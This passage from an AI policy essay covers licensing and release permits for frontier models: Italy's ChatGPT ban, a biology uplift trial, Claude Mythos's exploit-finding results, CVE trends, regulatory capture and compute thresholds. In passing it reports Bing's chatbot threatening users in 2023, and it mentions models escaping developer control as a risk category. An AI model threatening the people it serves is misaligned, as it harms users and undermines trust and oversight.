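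*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) expected licensing to achieve little. It noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. If language models followed the same trend, one that cost $100 million to train would cost little more than $2 million seven years later, and too many people could afford to train one for any government to police them. Licensing would therefore work for a few years at most.

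A few years may be what defenders need, though, because programmers can repair a lot of software in that time if they know what is coming. Existing law also leaves gaps between sectors. A banking regulator can tell a bank to stop using a model but cannot make the developer fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought existing law was insufficient. They wanted governments to require public evaluations of open models before release and to make developers give outside researchers access. They disagreed with Altman about whether governments should have the power to refuse a release.

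Italy was the first Western country to apply existing law to ChatGPT. On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's general privacy law, adopted in 2016. The Garante said OpenAI lacked a legal basis for using personal data to train its models and had not told people it was doing so. It also said ChatGPT made false statements about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

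In April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make, and the service returned on April 28, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice and given Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training. New users had to state their age, and Italians had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission.

Italy's Garante, a national regulator with no special powers over AI, got a leading developer, OpenAI, to change its product within a month. But the GDPR gives people a right to have false information about them corrected, and OpenAI told the Garante that correcting the model's output was technically impossible. It offered to delete information instead, and the Garante let the service return. The full investigation lasted until December 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it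 was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, and announced an appeal.

People also got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet restrictions rose. The size of the drop is hard to believe given how new ChatGPT was, but the quick recovery is plausible.

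The Italian case supports Kapoor and Narayanan on ordinary harms from a hosted product, but it is much less encouraging about severe harms. The Garante stepped in four months after launch, and only because OpenAI had mishandled personal data. If ChatGPT had been able to help people make weapons without violating privacy law, the authority would have had no grounds to act. When the Garante ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, anyone in Italy could still download the model behind it.

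### Freezing a young technology

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, has long defended what he calls permissionless innovation, the principle that inventors should be free to try things by default and that those who want to restrict them should have to show that serious harm is likely. His favorite example is the American internet of the 1990s, which grew under deliberately light rules. On this view, requiring licenses does damage that nobody can measure, because nobody sees the products that people would otherwise have invented.

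The British government made a more cautious version of the argument. In a speech on AI on October 26, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* quotes him asking how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don’t yet fully understand". But he did not want to leave everything to the companies. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*, he also said that "only governments can properly assess the risks of national security". He wanted testing to begin immediately, even though legislation would come later.

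The EU's AI Act shows that it is reasonable to worry that early legislation could lock in outdated rules. If the Commission's 2021 draft had become law in 2022, before negotiators added duties for foundation models, Europe would have had a detailed statute written for the previous generation of AI.

Technologies also become harder to change when governments do nothing, because companies build products, customers come to depend on them, and redesign gets more expensive each year. Social media, which senators repeatedly mentioned in May 2023, is an example. The risk that regulation will lock in early practices depends on the kind of rule. A law that names the tests a model must pass can go out of date within months, but a law that requires developers to report whatever tests they have run still applies when the tests change.

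### The dilemma of evidence

All four claims raise the choice behind California's SB 53, which was whether to act early on what may be the wrong rule or wait for proof that may arrive only with the harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. A young technology is easy to control but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and costly. The International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls the AI version the "evidence dilemma".

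A hypothetical example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the next generation of models may be able to cause $100 billion in harm. Restricting them now would prevent the harm but cost $5 billion in lost benefits, whether or not the danger is real. The government could instead require reports, at a cost of $1 billion. If the models are dangerous, the government learns this from the reports in time in 80% of cases and then imposes the restriction.

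| Average cost, in billions of dollars | If the chance of danger is 10% | If the chance of danger is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 1 |
| Require reports first | 3.4 | 1.24 |
| Restrict now | 5 | 5 |

Someone who puts the danger at 10% should want reports, while someone who puts it at 1% should prefer to wait, but only slightly. Reports are a compromise that gives up little for people who disagree about the risk. But if reports would reveal the danger less than about 63% of the time, someone who puts the risk at 10% should prefer restricting the models at once.

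Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating two kinds of rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on certain releases, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models or document risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

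They list 15 such measures, including registration, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025. The United States, Britain and Canada had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. After Bing's chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later see. Companies also pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies around 1965.

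The comparison is only partly fair. By 1965 researchers had spent 15 years linking smoking to lung cancer, so the industry was asking for evidence that already existed. No comparable body of work on AI and weapons existed in 2023. Casper and colleagues also dismiss the burden of registration as a little extra paperwork, overlooking the danger of leaks and the incentive to avoid tests that might produce bad results. Some rules also fall between their two kinds. A duty to finish an evaluation before release is formally a process rule, but it can delay a product by months.

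Opponents of early rules have a stricter test. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Governor Newsom made a similar argument three months earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047 and insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science".

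Newsom then asked a group of experts what such regulation would look like. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had proposed a national model register in 2023. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, defined evidence broadly, to include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. They noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. They recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and California's SB 53 followed much of that advice.

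Casper and colleagues had criticized Li by name four months earlier because she and four co-authors did not disclose their industry ties in a paper on evidence-based AI policy. Yet the two groups recommended many of the same measures. By 2025, researchers who disagreed sharply about the size of the risk could often agree that governments should collect more information.

### Biology: 153 novices in a laboratory

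If a chatbot can teach a beginner to make a virus, the grave risks of 2023 were real. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.

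The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off. The difference between the groups therefore directly measures marginal risk. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions. The people who judged their samples did not know which group each came from.

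Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but this difference could be due to chance. Its completion rate was also higher at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

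The trial's main result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can rule out a very large effect of these models on similar novices, but not a moderate one.

Models two years newer than GPT-4, with important safeguards removed, gave beginners at most a modest advantage. This supports those who called the biological risk speculative in 2023. A regulator that refused GPT-4 a license because of that risk would probably have prevented very little harm.

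Lee also appears to have been right about missing standards. The same models outscored experts on written biology tests, so licensing decisions based on those scores would have treated them as far more dangerous than the trial suggests. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not recognize these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

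Anthropic had already faced the dilemma with Claude Opus 4, a model from this trial. In May 2025, it released the model with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The trial suggests that those protections had little benefit against complete beginners. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then.

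### Computer security: Claude Mythos

In computer security, the evidence arrived suddenly. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published the results of its security tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the computer's owner never intended, such as taking over the computer.

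In tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 and came close another 29 times. Both models were also tested on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and the worst crash each could cause was graded from one to five. Opus 4.6's highest grade was three, which it reached once. Mythos reached five, meaning complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

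Finding and exploiting software flaws no longer took much skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning. One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found dozens of flaws, including one that human experts had missed for 27 years. Mythos gained these abilities through general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, rather than through specific training, much as Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023.

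These are a company's claims about its own product, and they make it look impressive, but outside testing supports them. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed both soon afterward.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the ability to develop exploits one of the main reasons Anthropic did not give Mythos a general release. The company first shared it with selected partners through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. The US government would soon be involved in release decisions too.

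### What attackers did in 2026

If models like these had caused a wave of attacks, it should show up in the records of software flaws. Security researchers number each publicly known flaw in a catalog called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by November 13, 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's program accounts for only 442 entries.

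The share that attackers are known to have exploited has held at about 1.4%. Different trackers count differently:

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | New flaws published | Flaws newly listed as exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | About 35,000, judging from the 1.4% share | 495 |
| VulnCheck | To November 13 | 100,222 | 1,363 |
| Zero Day Clock | First eight months | 57,883 | 674 |
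| Google | January to August | 5,045 in January, rising to 10,740 in August | 141 |

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the figures for the first half of the year and shows that the share had fallen from 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity concludes that fears about AI were "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that the effect so far was real but modest. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help, about the same rate as for other flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

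A steady 1.4% share is less comforting when the total is growing quickly, because the number of exploited flaws grows just as fast. If VulnCheck counted the same way all year, it listed 495 exploited flaws in the first six months and 868 in the next four and a half. That jump may partly reflect a change in counting, since Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogs including VulnCheck's, had only 674 by the end of August. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) uses a narrower count and reports a rise from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in eight months of 2026.

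The share is also a shaky measure. Zero Day Clock does not calculate it, since the total number of CVEs is growing partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, but when many new flaws enter the catalog, the exploited ones will tend to be newer even if attackers work no faster. Greig describes a case that offers more direct evidence of speed. An AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, and within four days of its disclosure Google saw a group of attackers using it. Five more groups followed within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to turn published flaws and patches into attacks.

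These figures cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April. Few attackers could have had access to it, so a low rate of exploitation could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the restriction worked. The 1,061 flaws are also only those that researchers found and reported, so the catalog does not show how many flaws attackers have found with AI.

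The burden on defenders is easier to see. Anthropic's partners and other researchers can now find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them. In April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos had found. Since October 26, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have accepted reports of minor flaws only in public, so that more people can help with them.

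Of the claims made in 2023, Mythos most weakens the one that grave risks were speculative, at least in this field. The capability arrived less than three years after Altman's Senate hearing, although the catastrophe some people feared has not followed. Mythos also weakens the claim that nobody could write a standard, since a test can show whether an exploit works. But a high score does not settle whether to release a model, because the same skill also helps defenders.

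Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to defend the targets has held up well. It is essentially what Project Glasswing set out to do. But Anthropic chose to give the defenders their head start, and no product safety law required it to.

The worry about acting too early was partly justified. A licensing agency founded in 2023 would have spent almost three years examining models that could do nothing like this, and it would have delayed some useful products. Waiting a year or two, as Lee suggested, would have done no harm here, provided that Congress used the time to prepare. Waiting for clear evidence would have left far less time. In March 2026, Anthropic still wrote that its best public model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and it announced Mythos the following month.

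## Would release permits protect the largest companies?

Even if Congress had timed licensing perfectly, release permits might still protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because a government that decides who may enter a market can keep new competitors out. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they should restrain.

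The argument that permits would protect the largest companies starts with the cost of testing, which is about the same for a small developer as for a large one because it depends on the model and not on who owns it. Large developers can easily afford it. They also know the most about testing, so a regulator will probably ask them to help write the tests, and they will tend to suggest tests that suit their own models and methods. Some newcomers then decide that entering the market isn't worth the money. This can happen even if the tests are useful and everyone involved is honest.

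### What a $10 million permit would do

Suppose a permit costs $10 million per model, for outside testers, security staff and lawyers, and each developer releases one model a year.

| Developer | Annual budget | Permit as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | $50 million | 20% |
| Mid-sized developer | $500 million | 2% |
| Large developer | $20 billion | 0.05% |

Waiting could cost the startup more than the permit. If the review takes three months, the startup spends another $12.5 million with nothing new to sell, while the large developer keeps selling its existing models.

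The permit could also stop the startup from trying at all. Suppose the startup has a 10% chance of earning $200 million, worth $20 million on average, and the attempt costs $14 million. It expects to gain $6 million, so it goes ahead. Adding a $10 million permit would turn that into an expected loss of $4 million, and the startup would stay out. If its earnings would all have come from a large developer's customers, keeping it out saves that developer $20 million on average, twice the price of the developer's own permit. The developer can therefore profit from the rule even though it also has to buy a permit, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs.

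Europe's GDPR had a similar effect after it came into force in 2018. The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% in the short run and were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The GDPR is not a permit system, but it shows that the cost of complying with a well-meant rule can push business toward the largest companies.

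### Why suspicion fell on OpenAI

The timing of OpenAI's call for licensing looked bad. A Google researcher's memo, leaked on May 4, 2023, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" (a lasting advantage over competitors) against free open-source models. Twelve days later, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Americans for Prosperity warned of "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* and wanted existing agencies to enforce existing laws first. The group campaigns against most new regulation, so its opposition was predictable.

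Other critics were harder to dismiss. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, also opposed licensing, and in its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) it urged Congress to analyze the questions carefully before acting, to protect innovation. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) described a more general problem with rules whose aims or effects do not match the risk they should reduce. In a 2023 brief for Stanford HAI, they warned that licensing could burden developers with few resources the most, impede useful safety research and give a few rich companies more market power. They added that many of these concerns also apply to registration, disclosure and audits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the brief, had himself proposed a national model register in July 2023, so the warning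 did not come only from opponents of oversight.

The best-known version of the argument that permits would protect the largest companies came from Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Wheeler drew on his experience running a program with more than three million airwave licenses. Broadcast licenses originally came with duties to promote competition and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed but kept the licenses. Wheeler concluded that licensing is an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment".

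Release permits would not have to exclude competitors the way broadcast licenses do. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but a regulator could give a release permit to every developer that passes the test, as with driver's licenses. Wheeler also argued that licensing would fail because anyone can download an open model. But if permits can't keep open models off the market, they can't do much to protect OpenAI from that competition.

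Wheeler agreed with Altman that AI needed standards and a dedicated agency, but he wanted both to cover the effects of all AI rather than only the largest models. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference even though nobody needed a license to make toys.

### What exemptions and ethics rules leave open

The obvious answer is to exempt small developers. Six days after Altman's testimony, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects working below a significant level of capability should not need licenses or audits. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

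If permits are required only above a high enough computing threshold, they hardly affect who can enter. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10²⁷ operations costs about $1.4 billion in chip time, so a $10 million permit adds less than 1%. But a run of 10²⁵ operations costs only about $14 million, and the same permit adds about 70%.

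David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, bases a complaint on this. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on November 30 that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and could give rich laboratories an edge. Sacks has an interest in startups, but his argument is arithmetically sound if compute is the only test.

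Lawmakers can limit the permit requirement to developers above a certain size. The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June 2026 placed its binding requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The permit in the example above would cost a company at that threshold 2% of its annual revenue, which is unlikely to stop it. But the rule would still apply to a challenger just as it became a serious rival, and any delay could matter more than the fee.

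Exemptions do less for startups that depend on someone else's model. A company that buys access to OpenAI's models doesn't need its own permit, but it has to wait until OpenAI gets one. If permits leave fewer developers in the market, the company may also pay more.

Other startups build on open-weight models. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) includes Sacks's examples of Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which both further trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Sacks was objecting to attempts to label Chinese models as stolen property, but permits raise the same problem, because if a model's developer never applies for an American permit, its American users may lose the model or have to apply themselves.

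Further training could also put a startup over the threshold. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a law counted all the compute behind a model, a startup that used as much again to train Kimi K2.5 further would pass 10²⁵ operations. A $500 million revenue test would not have exempted Cursor, whose annualized revenue had passed $1 billion by November 2025.

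Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, to stop companies from controlling the agency. Such rules can prevent an official from owning shares in a company or taking a job there straight after approving its model, but they can't give the official a source of knowledge independent of the companies. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked at a frontier company, so very strict rules might leave the agency without enough experts.

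For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Conflict-of-interest rules for a regulator's staff would do little to limit any of these.

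Supporters of permits also point out that the rule would burden only a handful of companies. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, counts five American developers that would meet the size and compute tests in a framework Anthropic published in June 2026: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count may be low, since Amazon and Microsoft also train large models, but most software companies would still be exempt. However, a regulator overseeing so few companies would depend on them for nearly all its information, and they would find it easier to agree on what to ask for than a much larger group would.

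Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, to an approval regime. Liability costs a newcomer nothing until something goes wrong. But it works worst on newcomers when the possible harm is very large, because a startup has even less money to pay victims than OpenAI does.

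### What the companies lobbied for

If permits protect large developers, those developers should want them. Their actual record is mixed:

| Date | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | Told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system |
| May 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Called for licensing the most capable models in the United States |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Opposed California's SB 1047 |
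| August 2024 | Anthropic | Said that SB 1047, after amendments, probably did more good than harm |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Asked the federal government to override state AI laws |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed California's SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Called for compulsory testing and a government power to block releases |

OpenAI's support for licensing was brief. Eight days after asking the Senate for licensing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules.

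SB 1047 was a good test of the capture argument. It exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and complying would have cost OpenAI, Google and Meta little. All three opposed it anyway, as did many startups and their investors. The large companies apparently expected to lose more from liability and state enforcement than they would gain from weaker competition.

None of this proves that Altman was sincere in 2023. By 2025, Chinese developers were giving away strong models, and an American license would have restrained OpenAI but not them. Self-interest can explain both his request for rules and his later opposition to them. But if both count as evidence of capture, lobbying can't be used to judge whether permits reduce competition. No Western country has required release permits by law, so nobody has been able to measure their effect on market entry.

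Companies may have captured policy mainly by weakening it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried most that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Gary Marcus expressed the same concern in *Crisis point in AI?* in November 2023, calling France and Germany's attempt to remove binding duties for foundation models from the AI Act possible regulatory capture. Mistral, the French company that stood to benefit, was then seven months old, so startups can shape rules in their favor too.

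Industry had the lobbyists to try to influence the rules for release permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that companies and their trade groups had hired 85% of them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic is the main exception to the trend toward asking for less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that disclosure was no longer enough. He reasoned that transparency laws suited a time when nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that this time had ended with Claude Mythos. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted qualified outsiders to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted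 that the proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

Anthropic's staff turned these ideas into a draft federal bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on September 29, with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days.

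The government's power to block a model would be narrow. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could suspend the model for 45 days at first, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

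Sacks said the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). 陈 thought that established companies could adapt cheaply while newcomers would face a high cost of entry. But Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that have a model above the compute threshold and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Most newcomers would therefore face that cost only after they had succeeded, except for startups that raise billions and spend them on research before they have much to sell.

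Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves, without a license or government standards to meet. Developers could also pay their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage investments, and they gave top grades to many that failed.

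The rules for the court also favored developers. A judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

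TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then gave a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. He compared the court procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the company, and that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo.

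In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text, that his team had exceeded its task and that the language on state laws was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

The draft looks more like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government than from startups. That is still regulatory capture if it succeeds. To fix it, Congress would need to let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators and make it easier to stop a dangerous model, whereas exempting more small companies would not help.

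### When companies want clearer rules

Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary decisions. In June 2026, the White House used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners approved by the administration. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that tech companies had counted on Trump's hands-off approach, and that some now missed the Biden administration's approach.

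Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process" and objected to one-off licensing decisions. An adviser to several leading developers said the companies were "walking on eggshells" because complaining might bring more controls. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, called the system "almost vibes-based".

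A developer can therefore support a formal permit without hoping to keep rivals out. If the alternative is a decision by officials who publish no criteria, even a strict rule may be an improvement, because the developer can plan for it. Small developers might benefit most, since a startup usually can't send executives to the White House to argue about a release, as a large company can.

### A head start for chosen customers

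When a developer gives a model to selected partners first, those partners may gain an advantage over their own competitors. This practice predates government vetting. Microsoft had an early version of GPT-4 in Bing five weeks before OpenAI released the model.

Suppose a new model makes programmers 20% more productive, and the developer's partners get it three months early. A partner that spends $2 billion a year on programmers gains about $100 million worth of extra work. Its competitors can't get the model during those months at any price. If the same partners get every new model early, they could stay ahead most of the time.

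The head start can be justified, because the repairs that Project Glasswing's partners make with Mythos also protect people who never had access to it. Restricting partners to defensive work would reduce their commercial advantage, but security companies would keep some of it because their customers pay them to find flaws.

A customer that one developer turns down can normally try another, but not if officials approve the customer list for every leading model. The developer keeps the longest head start because it can use the model internally to write software and build its next model. A permit that covers release but not internal use would extend that lead by the length of the review.

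## Which models can a release rule reach?

A law that requires a permit, or even a report, has to define which models it covers. Most Western laws and proposals for frontier models have done this by training compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 still does. A threshold is useful only if someone can work out which models exceed it.

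### Six operations per parameter per token

The rule of thumb for training compute comes from the arithmetic inside a language model. When the model processes a token, it multiplies nearly every parameter *w* by an incoming number *x* and adds the product to a running total. Predicting the next token therefore takes only two operations per parameter.

To correct the parameters, the training software also works backward from the error in the prediction. For each running total, it calculates a number *g*, which measures how much the error would change if that total changed slightly. It multiplies *g* by *x* to calculate how to adjust the parameter. It also multiplies *g* by *w* to calculate how the incoming number affected the error, which it uses to correct the previous layer. It adds each product to another running total, so the two multiplications and two additions make four more operations.

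For *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is therefore:

C ≈ (2 + 4) × N × D = 6ND

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularized this estimate in 2020. They wrote *D* as the number of tokens in each batch times the number of training steps, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Aktagon's summary of their paper. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another, which takes more work as the text gets longer.

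Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train its largest Llama 3 model. This is almost four times the EU threshold but 38% of the American one. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while Biden's order did not require Meta to report it.

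Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the parameters in use, and applies the formula to a range of open-weight models. The same method gives these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
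| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

Qwen3-8B is small enough to run on a good laptop, yet it took about five times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

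### Why lawmakers chose compute

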